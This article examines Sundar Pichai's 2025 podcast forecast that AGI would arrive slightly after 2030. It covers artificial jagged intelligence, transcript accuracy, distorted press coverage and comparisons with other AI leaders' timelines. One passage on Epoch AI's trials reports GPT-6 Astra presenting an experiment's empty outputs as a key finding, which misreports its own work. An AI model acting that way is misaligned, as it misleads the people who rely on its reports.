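# Sundar Pichai's 2025 forecast that AGI would arrive slightly after 2030

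## What did Pichai say about AGI and 2030?

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not quite arrive by 2030 and would come "slightly after that". He said this in an interview with the computer scientist and podcaster Lex Fridman, released on 5 June 2025 as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#471* (2025). A day later, Fridman's clips channel posted a ten-minute clip, Lex Clips' *Google CEO* (2025), with the question about AGI and 2030 in its title.

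Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. It has no agreed test, and definitions differ widely in how much they demand. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines it as programs that can do "virtually any cognitive task as well as any human". Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, prefers a scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, his "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the whole human range, up to developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a level above both, at which AI is far better than people across all those fields. A forecast of when AI will reach one of these levels is called a timeline.

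Pichai runs Google, while Demis Hassabis runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, which Pichai formed by merging DeepMind with Google Brain. Pichai's view of AI progress is therefore partly second-hand, and he was open about this. A few minutes before the AGI question, he said that Google's researchers "think there is more headroom to be had here".

The conversation took place in late May 2025. Google staff showed Fridman some products shortly beforehand, and the man demonstrating a pair of smart glasses asked whether he had caught Google I/O "last week". Google held that conference on 20 and 21 May. The Singju Post (2025) transcribed a separate interview that Pichai gave to Bloomberg's Emily Chang in the week of the podcast's release.

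### The exchange

The passage on AGI runs from 38:07 to 41:58 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's official *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, which uses the video's timestamps. It takes up less than four minutes of a nearly two-hour interview. The audio version opens with several minutes of sponsor messages, and the podcast's episode page lists the same chapter as starting at 43:46.

Fridman asked Pichai when he thought we would have AGI, and whether 2030 was a possibility. He called this "another kitchen question", since Pichai had just told him that he and Google's senior AI people sometimes discuss the limits of AI progress in the office micro kitchens. The tone stayed about that informal. Fridman "loosely defined" AGI as "human expert level at a lot of the main fields" that people pursue, and ASI as what AGI would become, presumably quickly, once it could improve itself.

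Fridman brought up the year 2030, and Pichai was responding to it. The phrase "Pichai's 2030 prediction" on its own leaves out that context.

Before answering, Pichai added another term, AJI, for "artificial jagged intelligence", meaning AI that makes dramatic progress but still fails at easy things. "I feel like we are in the AJI phase," he said. He then complained about the question, because "we constantly move the line of what it means to be AGI". He saw "glimpses" of AGI when he rode in one of Alphabet's driverless Waymo taxis through a San Francisco crowd, and when he used Google's Gemini Live assistant to ask about the world around him. (Here the podcast cuts to a clip in which a user asks what a skinny building is doing in the neighborhood, and the assistant replies that it is a street light.) But other things he saw made it obvious to him that AI was still "far from AGI".

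Pichai said he would answer the question, but first added, "I almost feel the term doesn't matter." He said he knew that progress by 2030 would be dramatic and that people would by then be dealing with its good and bad consequences "in a big way". He said they might still be arguing about the term, or maybe Gemini, Google's own AI model, could tell them in 2030 when AGI had arrived.

"I would say we will just fall short of that timeline," Pichai then said, adding that AGI would "take a bit longer". After a short digression into the history of DeepMind and Google Brain, he returned to the forecast: "I don't think we'll quite get there by 2030." His sense was that "it's slightly after that". He repeated that the definition didn't matter, and ended by saying that there needs to be some system for disclosing which videos AI has made.

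Fridman never asked Pichai how long "slightly" was. He moved on to software tools and interface design, and dates did not come up again in that part of the conversation.

"A little after 2030" is therefore a fair paraphrase, but Pichai didn't say those words. A direct quotation that reads "slightly after 2030" combines two of his clauses.

### How far the wording can be trusted

Fridman's team warns at the top of the official transcript that a human made it and that it may have errors, and it does have some. Readers can check the important passages against two machine transcripts of the audio of Lex Fridman Podcast *#471*, an unedited one from the transcription firm Speak and another from the podcast app Metacast.

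All three transcripts have "slightly after that" and "we will just fall short of that", though Speak's follows the second phrase with "ai" where the other two have "timeline". Speak's software often prints "ai" for ordinary words, so this difference matters little. A tidied version on the site CEOInterviews.AI, *#471* (2026), also has both phrases, but it is weak evidence because it skips the fifteen minutes just before them and dates the episode to July 2026. The two machine transcripts are not entirely independent, since both print "numeric letters" where the human transcriber heard "numerical errors". Even so, the attribution to Pichai is secure, because the human and machine transcripts match on a short, plain phrase and he made the same point twice in different words about a minute apart.

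The sentence "Will the AI think it has reached AGI by 2030?" in the middle of the passage looks like a slip. Taken literally, it would make the forecast a prediction about an AI's opinion of itself. But both machine transcripts have the same words, so Pichai very probably said them. The most likely explanation is that he was continuing his joke about Gemini settling the matter in 2030. The words that follow are plainly about building AGI, since he said that "we" would fall short and then went straight to DeepMind's old schedule for achieving it. When he repeated the forecast, he did not mention the AI's opinion.

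The official transcript is much less dependable a few minutes later, when Fridman asks for Pichai's "p(doom)", the probability that AGI and then ASI destroy human civilization. The answer appears twice, because the episode opens with a highlight reel that includes it, and the two transcriptions have opposite meanings. At 1:38 Pichai is optimistic, "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In the last part of the full answer, which starts at 45:50, the words "but that doesn't mean" are missing, so he seems to call the risk high.

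Both machine transcripts include the missing words. Metacast's puts a comma after them, as if Pichai had started one sentence and abandoned it for another: "that doesn't mean, I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". This reading is better because he goes on to say "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", and the "but" makes little sense unless he had just conceded a high risk. Still, it depends on a comma that software added, so anyone quoting Pichai on catastrophe should listen to the audio first.

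### DeepMind's twenty years

Pichai gave very little reasoning for his date beyond a comparison with DeepMind's early expectations. In 2010, he said, its people "talked about a 20-year timeframe to achieve AGI", which he found "kind of fascinating to see". Those 20 years would end in 2030, so his forecast can be read as a slight delay to that timeframe.

He also recalled 2012, when Jeff Dean of Google Brain showed colleagues a neural network that could recognize a picture of a cat, and the purchase of DeepMind two years later. "We all talked about couple decades," he said. Two decades from 2012 or 2014 would end in 2032 or 2034, so a date slightly after 2030 would match that estimate. Pichai did not make this calculation, however, and it may read too much into a loose remark.

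The 20-year figure is well documented. Hassabis told the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2024 that when he and his colleagues started DeepMind, "we thought of it as a 20-year project", and that he believed they were on track. In a 2026 interview with Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis transcribed, he said the founders had estimated about twenty years by extrapolating the growth in computing power and the improvement in algorithms, at a time when almost nobody else was working on AI. Legg used to write blog posts with predictions like this.

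This lends some support to Pichai's date, but Hassabis has used "on track" to cover a wide range of dates. In the 2024 interview he also said he wouldn't be surprised by AGI-like systems "within the next decade", which extends to 2034. In the week of Pichai's podcast, Fortune (2025) reported Hassabis as saying that DeepMind was "dead on track" to possibly create AGI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. These statements do show that Pichai's "slightly after" fell comfortably within the range given by the head of his own laboratory, and that 2030 was already a significant date at Google before Fridman brought it up.

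### What he was and wasn't claiming

The answer contains three claims, and people who cite it tend to run them together. They can come true or fail separately.

Testing the claim that AGI will not arrive by 2030 requires a fixed definition of AGI. A system that met the definition in 2028, for example, would disprove the claim early, but nobody can confirm it until the deadline has passed, and "by 2030" could mean the start or the end of that year. The result depends mostly on the definition. Fridman's requires expert performance in many main fields, without mentioning weaknesses elsewhere, so a system that matched experts in law, medicine and programming but could not reliably count the letters in a word might well pass. The same system would fail Davidson's definition, which covers virtually any cognitive task.

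Legg gives minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after that, The Decoder reports. If minimal AGI did come in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Someone who accepted this timeline could say that Pichai was wrong about minimal AGI but almost exactly right about full AGI. Pichai neither adopted nor rejected Fridman's definition, and his complaint about the moving line suggests that he expected the argument to continue whatever the systems could do.

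Pichai's forecast that AGI will come slightly after 2030 also has no upper limit. Against a 20-year schedule, an overrun of two or three years would seem to fit "slightly", and an arrival in 2045 clearly would not. A fair test of the forecast would need a cut-off year somewhere between the two, and Pichai never named one.

His remaining claim was that by 2030 society would be dealing "in a big way" with the effects of AI, good and bad, whatever anyone called the technology. This claim does not depend on AGI, so disputes over the label would not affect it, which seems to be why he kept returning to it. One could check it against employment and productivity figures, scientific output, the volume of AI-enabled fraud, or the time courts and legislatures spend on AI. But "in a big way" is vague, and the only concrete problem he mentioned in the exchange was telling AI-generated video from real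 video.

Pichai was also surest of his claim that progress would be dramatic. He introduced it with "what I know", and followed it with "that I strongly feel" and, a moment later, "that I believe in". He was more tentative about the date, using "I would say" and "my sense is". He talked about dramatic progress before he gave the date and again immediately afterwards, each time indicating that he thought the date mattered less.

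Pichai gave no probability or range of years for any of this. He may just avoid giving numbers on such questions. A few minutes later, Fridman put his own p(doom) at about 10% and asked for Pichai's, and Pichai didn't give a number.

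## What is "artificial jagged intelligence"?

Pichai's term artificial jagged intelligence (AJI) refers to an unevenness that researchers call jaggedness, in which AI does very well at some things people find hard and fails at some they find easy. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe the idea as "inherently anthropocentric". They point out that nobody is equally good at everything, so an AI system is jagged only if its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human ones.

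On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Pichai gave two examples of AI models failing at easy tasks. He said they make "numerical errors" and that counting the Rs in "strawberry" "seems to trip up most models". He didn't mention a mistake by the Waymo taxi or the Gemini Live assistant, though he called the car "sometimes impatient".

### Why a model miscounts the Rs

For a long time, chatbots answered that "strawberry" has two Rs instead of three because of how the word is represented in the model's input.

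Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into chunks called tokens, which are usually whole words or pieces of words. The wiki entry *Jagged Intelligence* gives the pieces of "strawberry" as "str" and "awberry", though the split varies between tokenizers. The tokenizer then replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. The model receives only these numbers, which don't indicate the letters in each token.

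To get the right answer, the model must have learned from its training text that "str" contains one R and "awberry" two, and then add them up. People rarely write such facts down, because anyone who can see the word doesn't need them. A model that answers immediately is therefore likely to produce a plausible number without counting. Asking it to spell the word first usually helps, because each letter then becomes a separate token.

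A person given only the numbers would do no better, so the mistake is poor evidence about a model's ability to reason. Early models also answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The wiki entry attributes this error to interference from Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. That explanation is harder to confirm than the one about tokens, but if the causes are this different, fixing one gap will not necessarily help with another.

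### Where the term came from

Pichai said he didn't know who had used the term first and guessed Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI. Karpathy had used a similar term, "Jagged Intelligence", as the heading of a post on X on 25 July 2024, calling it "the word I came up with" for this mixture of abilities. His examples included the 9.11 mistake and nonsensical moves at tic-tac-toe. A copy of the post, also titled *Jagged Intelligence*, also includes an example in which ChatGPT counted only two of the three Rs in "barrier".

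Three minutes after the post appeared, the business professor Ethan Mollick replied that he and his colleagues had written about the "jagged frontier" of AI the year before. Karpathy answered, "I'm really doubting myself now maybe I had come across it." Garson O'Toole (2026), who traced the exchange in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, concluded that the earlier paper had probably inspired Karpathy.

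That paper is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School, Mollick and seven colleagues posted in September 2023. The frontier is the boundary between tasks that AI does easily and others, "seemingly similar in difficulty level", that it can't do. In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, the researchers randomly assigned some to work with GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. The researchers also set a business problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those without it.

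Dell'Acqua and colleagues were writing about which tasks to hand over to AI, while Karpathy was describing the models themselves. Pichai's longer phrase plays on AGI by replacing "general" with "jagged". It suggests that a system is either jagged or general, but whether that is true depends on how AGI is defined.

### One system, two dates

Suppose an AI system takes tests in ten fields, and the human standard in each is 80 out of 100. It scores 95 in eight fields and 30 in the other two, for an average of (8 × 95 + 2 × 30) ÷ 10 = 82. It would pass a test of AGI that requires an average of 80, but fail one that requires 80 in every field.

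The choice of test also affects the forecast date. If the two weak fields improve by 10 points a year, the system will take another five years to pass the stricter test, or two years if they improve by 25 points a year. At the slower rate, two forecasters who agree on the system's abilities and rate of improvement could still put AGI five years apart because they use different tests.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this in *A Definition of AGI*, published four months after the podcast. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took their list of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They adapted the tasks from tests that psychologists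 give to people.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
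| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 had full marks in two areas but zero for storing long-term memories, which means learning something new and remembering it later, such as a user's corrections or the plot of a film. Between the two models, the total more than doubled, while the lowest score stayed at zero. OpenAI released them 29 months apart, so a straight line through the totals would reach 100 in early 2029. A line through the memory storage scores would never reach 100. Two points are too few for a forecast, but they show the same contrast as the invented example.

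A total of 100 requires full marks in every area, so a system that is brilliant in some areas and hopeless in others can't meet this definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also notes that jagged systems fail because the definition requires parity across the whole profile. The partial scores are more questionable. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage. It would still earn nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions could count as generally intelligent.

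*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises a related objection, that an ordinary average lets exceptional performance in one area hide a complete absence of ability in another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. With this method, the system in the invented example scores about 75 instead of 82, putting it below the pass mark. But GPT-5 scores zero overall because of its single zero for memory, which seems too harsh for a model that had plainly improved a great deal.

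Morris and colleagues measure the unevenness of a model's performance separately from its level. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. This gives the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, which they cap at three in either direction in their worked example. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks. A model with the same result on every task has an index of zero, even if it is terrible at all of them.

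They calculated the index for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that Fridman praised on the podcast, using only two tasks. It scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above on the mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, for an index of 0.91. On this evidence Gemini became less jagged, mainly because its puzzle score rose. The figures are meant only as an illustration, and they compare the model with experts in mathematics but with ordinary people on the puzzles. The cap also hides some of the unevenness. A model ten standard deviations above people at one task and two above at the other would have an index of only 0.5.

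### Proofs and office work in late 2026

By late 2026, the gap between what AI did best and worst was at a much higher level than counting letters. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis that November. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been unproved since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

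*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published the same month, tested six models on work from Hong's employer, the research group Epoch AI. All six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its staff on every task. They included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round that Epoch ran in October, with 11 tasks including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average, and that the models did better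 at clearly defined work such as coding than at work requiring judgment. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a tight limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under study.

Benchmarks give little warning of this kind of mistake. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and 164 on its software index, which looks fairly even. But benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, which tends to exclude judgment.

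No model passed any task, but the choice of tasks affects how to interpret that result. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could now produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If the testers remove each task once AI can do it, the number of passes will stay near zero however good the models become. The result is still strong evidence that gaps remain, but much weaker evidence that they aren't closing.

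Mollick, who had helped introduce the word "jagged", reached a similar view from his own trials. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) used a fairly modest definition of AGI, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judged the new model "almost" AGI. He wrote that the jaggedness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". For example, he asked for a website recreating a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

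When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI president Greg Brockman was saying AGI had arrived.

### Whether jaggedness supports a date

Pichai brought up AJI just before forecasting that AGI would arrive slightly after 2030, but jaggedness is no reason to prefer 2031 to 2027 or 2045. It is a good reason to think that AGI had not arrived by June 2025, at least under a strict definition, because a single serious gap would rule it out. To predict a date, a forecaster would have to decide which gaps matter and estimate how quickly the slowest of them will close, and Pichai did neither.

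In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (February 2026), Epoch researcher Anson Ho made estimates of this kind for parts of his own job. He gave AI a 5% chance of turning data into a publishable article by the end of the year, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. He also tried having AI move a finished article onto a website, but it failed on the footnotes. He gave AI a 10% chance of managing that task by the end of the year, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. These are one person's guesses, but they can be checked against what happens.

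It is hard to derive a date for AGI from such guesses. If AGI required ten abilities that arrived independently, each with an even chance of arriving by 2029, the chance of having them all by then would be about one in a thousand. The true chance would be far higher because one advance often closes several gaps, but nobody knows how much higher. The example shows only that a strict definition of AGI tends to push the date back.

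Researchers disagree about whether the gaps will close. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge the opposite view, that it belongs to one stage of development and that a sufficiently advanced AGI could teach itself whatever it lacked. Karpathy gave a reason for it to last in a review of the year that another site reposted as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026). He wrote that AI companies train their models on tasks resembling the benchmarks, where a program can check the answers, and so "grow jaggies" to cover them. Ability rises sharply wherever checking is easy. That fits late 2026 well, which saw both a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a misread pilot experiment.

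The chart-making task and the improvement in Gemini's visual reasoning show that some gaps close. They don't show that the overall profile is becoming even, because the strong areas keep improving too. But AGI doesn't require an even profile. Morris and colleagues treat it as a minimum level of ability across the board, which some abilities can exceed. If the system in the invented example raised its two weak fields to 85 while the other eight went far beyond any human expert, it would pass even the strict test and be more jagged than before. In that case, Pichai's AJI phase could continue long after AGI had arrived.

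## How was the forecast reported?

Business Insider and Axios both wrote about the podcast in June 2025, and neither led with the date. Business Insider's article, *AI leaders have a new term for the fact that their models* (2025), was about AJI. Its headline and the three bullet points below it don't mention 2030. The forecast comes near the end, where the writer says that DeepMind's team talked in 2010 about a 20-year timeline and that Pichai "thinks it'll take a little longer than that". The same sentence mentions 2030 only as the year by which he expected "mind-blowing progress".

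The article is a fair account of the forecast. On the podcast, Pichai said AGI would "take a bit longer" just before he mentioned DeepMind's 20 years. The article also includes his admission that he didn't know who first used the term AJI. But one bullet point describes Pichai as calling AJI "the precursor to AGI", when he said only that we are in the AJI phase, not that it must end before AGI can begin. The article ends with a joke that AI first needs to learn to spell "strawberry", although Pichai's complaint was about counting the Rs.

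### Altered quotations and lost qualifications

Other sites changed his words more. Briefly's *AI leaders have a new term for the fact that their models*, a short digest of the Business Insider article, presented the paraphrase as a first-person quotation, "I think it'll take a little longer than that." Pichai never said that sentence, though its meaning is close to what he said. Anyone who searches the transcript for it won't find it, and may wrongly conclude that the forecast was made up too.

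The news site OfficeChai made a smaller change to a real quote. It dropped "think it" from Pichai's odd question, "Will the AI think it has reached AGI by 2030?", but kept the quotation marks. The edited question is about whether AGI will exist, which is very probably what he meant, but readers of that version can't see the slip and judge it for themselves.

*From Genius to Gaffe* (PG, 2025), an article on the technology site TechRounder, credited Pichai with coining AJI and Karpathy only with "earlier insights". This contradicts Pichai's own disclaimer on the podcast. The mistake doesn't affect the date, but it makes AJI look like Pichai's own theory. The article also adds causes, industry impacts and remedies that he never discussed.

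The CEOInterviews.AI page for the Lex Fridman Podcast episode makes a more serious change by presenting his guess as a firm prediction. It lists the key takeaway "AGI will arrive slightly after 2030, not by 2030". A table headed "Numbers and commitments" gives 2030 as the year by which AGI will not be achieved, alongside the number of paid rides Waymo had completed. The site advertises this summary as checked against a verified transcript, and the forecast date is right, but the summary omits "my sense is" and his insistence that the definition didn't matter. Because the page also dates the 2025 interview to July 2026, a reader could easily think that Pichai had seen another year of progress and still expected AGI slightly after 2030.

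### What the larger outlets picked out

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column about technology executives who warn that AI could destroy humanity, quoted Pichai as "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios, but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The ellipsis replaces the ambiguous words "that doesn't mean", so readers couldn't tell that the sentence could be read another way. PPC Land (2025), a marketing trade publication, had reported the same remark about a week earlier, along with his argument that people would cooperate more if the danger grew.

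The date may have attracted little attention because a similar one had already been reported. Two weeks before the podcast came out, Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) covered Hassabis and Google co-founder Sergey Brin discussing AGI on stage at Google I/O. Axios put the industry's predictions at two to ten years away, or roughly 2027 to 2035. Pichai's answer was well inside that range and close to the date in the headline.

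The forecast is also easy to miss in later lists of AGI predictions. An NDTV round-up, which centers on a newer forecast from Hassabis, includes Pichai but introduces him with a more recent remark about how often he and Hassabis discuss AGI. Even getAbstract's summary of the Lex Clips video, which has the question about 2030 in its title, lists AJI first among the takeaways.

### The Bloomberg interview

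Bloomberg's Emily Chang interviewed Pichai on stage at the Bloomberg Tech summit in San Francisco on the evening of 4 June 2025. The podcast came out the next day, but he had recorded it in late May, before the Bloomberg interview.

Most of the interview was about Google's business, and Pichai was wary of long-range predictions. When Chang asked how AI would affect Google's workforce in the long term, he said it was "a bit pointless to think that far ahead", according to The Singju Post's transcript. She then cited a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five years. Pichai said people should take the concern seriously, but he objected to such specific numbers. He said similar predictions about automation over the past 20 years hadn't "quite played out that way".

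Near the end, Chang asked about the limits of AI: "is it possible we don't reach AGI?"

"Oh, it's entirely possible," Pichai said. He added that he saw a lot of progress ahead, both from the ideas Google was already working on and from newer ones it was trying. But he said technologies sometimes hit "a temporary plateau", and he didn't think anyone could say for sure whether the field was currently on "an absolute path to AGI". He found the pace staggering and expected it to continue, though he said "there could be limitations in the technology".

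Pichai used driving as an example. He said Waymo's cars were doing very well, but "a kid" can learn to drive in about 20 hours. The comparison concerns how much training a system needs to learn something new, a different weakness from miscounting letters. He concluded that "we are quite far from a generalized technology". Chang then moved on to his hobby of programming with AI tools. She hadn't asked when AGI would arrive, and neither of them had mentioned hardware in this exchange.

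Julia Love's Bloomberg article, *Alphabet CEO expects to keep hiring engineers as AI advances*, led with Pichai's hiring plans and quoted his line about nobody being sure. Mezha's *Alphabet will continue to hire engineers despite the rapid development of AI* paraphrased the same line fairly. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bloomberg Interviewed Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai* (2025) included a long summary by Google's Gemini that left out his answer about AGI.

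In *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai*, Sultanli (2025) presented a reworded version of Pichai's answer as a direct quotation. It has him saying that "there are always moments of sustained progress followed by plateaus", and that it is "too early to say definitively" whether AI is heading for AGI. Pichai had said only that a plateau might come. The site publishes in both Azerbaijani and English, so the changes may have come from translating his answer into Azerbaijani and back.

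### How "entirely possible" became "impossible"

The worst distortion was in Windows Central's *Google CEO says AGI is impossible with today's tech*, by Kevin Okemwa. He credited the remarks to an Instagram account called @artificialintelligenceee and embedded its post. The article doesn't mention Bloomberg, Chang or the conference, so readers had no pointer to the original interview.

Without Chang's question, it is unclear what "entirely possible" refers to. Okemwa supplied a version of the question that included hardware, and the article stated the claim more strongly in its more prominent parts. Two other Windows Central articles, including *Sam Altman says "current computers were designed for a world without AI"*, then repeated the claim.

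| Where | The claim about AGI |
|---|---|
| On stage | It is "entirely possible" that we don't reach it |
| Text of the article | It is "entirely possible" not to reach it with current hardware |
| Line under the headline | Reaching it with current hardware will be "highly challenging" |
| Headline | It is "impossible with today's tech" |
| The two further articles | It is "next to impossible" with today's systems |

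The article's text has the "not" in the right place, but the headline moves it, which reverses the meaning. Saying that AGI might not arrive doesn't imply that it is impossible. Someone who gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving could have given Chang the same answer as Pichai.

The mention of hardware probably came from an earlier Windows Central story, which reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, believed AGI was achievable with current hardware. Okemwa's article quotes another of Altman's remarks about devices and presents Pichai as commenting "on the same topic". The Instagram post may also have framed the clip that way. The article includes enough of Pichai's answer to refute its own headline, since he then says he is "very optimistic on seeing a lot of progress".

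### Do the two interviews conflict?

On the podcast, Pichai guessed that AGI would arrive slightly after 2030. About a week later, he told Chang that it might never arrive. These answers are compatible, because someone can give a best guess for the date and still see a substantial chance that AGI never arrives.

A person could tell Fridman "slightly after that" and Chang "entirely possible" without changing their mind. For example, they might believe that in 100 equally likely futures, AGI arrives by the end of 2030 in 20, from 2031 to 2033 in 40, later in 25, and never in 15. If these futures are ordered by arrival date, with the "never" futures last, the 50th falls between 2031 and 2033. These numbers are invented, since Pichai gave none.

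The example also shows how little we can infer from the date about the chance that AGI never arrives. If AGI never arrived in 35 of the futures and came after 2033 in only five, the middle date would be the same. There would be no middle date only if AGI failed to arrive in more than half of them. Pichai's date may not rule out even that, because Fridman asked when we would have AGI, and Pichai may have answered on the assumption that it would arrive.

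One of Pichai's reasons for doubt, a temporary plateau, would delay AGI. If progress stopped for five years from 2028, for example, AGI that would have arrived in 2032 would arrive in 2037, which is hard to call "slightly after" 2030. The other, a fundamental limitation in the technology, could prevent AGI altogether. Pichai mentioned both possibilities to Chang but didn't say which he considered more likely.

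Pichai evidently saw no conflict between saying "quite far from a generalized technology" and forecasting AGI in five or six years, though the phrase suggests a longer wait. He had also called AI "far from AGI" on the podcast, less than two minutes before giving his date. Current systems can be far from AGI in ability and still get there fairly soon if progress is fast.

Pichai also expressed some doubt on the Lex Fridman Podcast. A few minutes before the AGI question, Fridman asked whether progress would hit a wall. Pichai said he asks himself every year whether ten times more computing power will bring further progress. He called this "tougher to say" and committed only to "the year ahead", though a forecast for the early 2030s depends on several more years of progress.

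Someone who heard only the podcast could therefore mistake Pichai's date for a promise, while someone who saw only the Bloomberg interview wouldn't know that he had a date in mind. Windows Central covered both interviews, but its article on the podcast, Okemwa's *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom*, didn't mention the AGI forecast. The article relied on Axios's report and copied its quotation, including the ellipsis. Someone who read both Windows Central articles would learn that Pichai considered AGI impossible with today's technology and the risk of AI destroying humanity "pretty high", but not that he expected AGI within a decade.

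## How did the forecast compare with those of other AI leaders, then and since?

In mid-2025, Pichai expected AGI later than most other AI leaders did, though usually by only a few years. The table compares his forecast with six others. The leaders were not all forecasting the same thing, so the third column shows what each one expected to arrive.

| Leader | View in mid-2025 | What had to arrive | Later statement |
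|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Slightly after 2030 | AGI, which he did not define | May 2026: three to five years or five to ten, leaning towards the sooner |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Just after 2030 | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | October 2026: two to three years |
| Sergey Brin, Google | Just before 2030 | AGI, which he did not define | – |
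| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Probably by January 2029 | AI that can do what very skilled people in important jobs do | February 2026: early superintelligence perhaps a couple of years away |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Possibly 2026, more likely 2027 or so | "Powerful AI", better than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | January 2026: perhaps only one to two years, perhaps much longer |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2025 or 2026 | AI smarter than any human at anything | January 2026: by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
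| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Several years to a decade, possibly much longer | Human-level AI | Late 2025: left Meta to work on a different kind of AI |

### Before or after 2030

Brin and Hassabis gave their dates on stage at Google I/O on 20 May 2025, in an interview with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz. They had to choose whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said just before and Hassabis said just after, Axios reported. Hassabis joked that Brin only has to call for AGI, while he has to work out how to deliver it.

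The gap between them may have been small, since "just before" and "just after" could mean 2029 and 2031. Hassabis had reasons for caution. He thought the field would probably need a couple more big breakthroughs, though he said reasoning models, which do extra computing before they answer, might already be part of one. He also sets a high bar for AGI. In his 2026 interview with Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis transcribed, he defined it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has", because the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. Someone with a less demanding definition could expect the same progress and still choose the earlier date.

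When Fridman asked Pichai about 2030 about a week later, Pichai gave the same answer as Hassabis. The two forecasts are not independent, because Pichai bases his view of AI progress partly on the work of Hassabis's lab.

### Different definitions or different speeds?

Altman told Bloomberg Businessweek in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029, at least two years before Pichai's date. But Altman roughly defined AGI as a system that can do what very skilled people in important jobs can do. A system with uneven abilities could meet that standard and still fail Hassabis's, so the different definitions could explain much of the gap between the OpenAI and Google forecasts.

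This explanation works less well for Amodei. He dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he defined in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write very good novels. It could work on a task by itself for days or weeks, and its owners could run millions of copies at once. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 but said it might take much longer. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports this remark second-hand.

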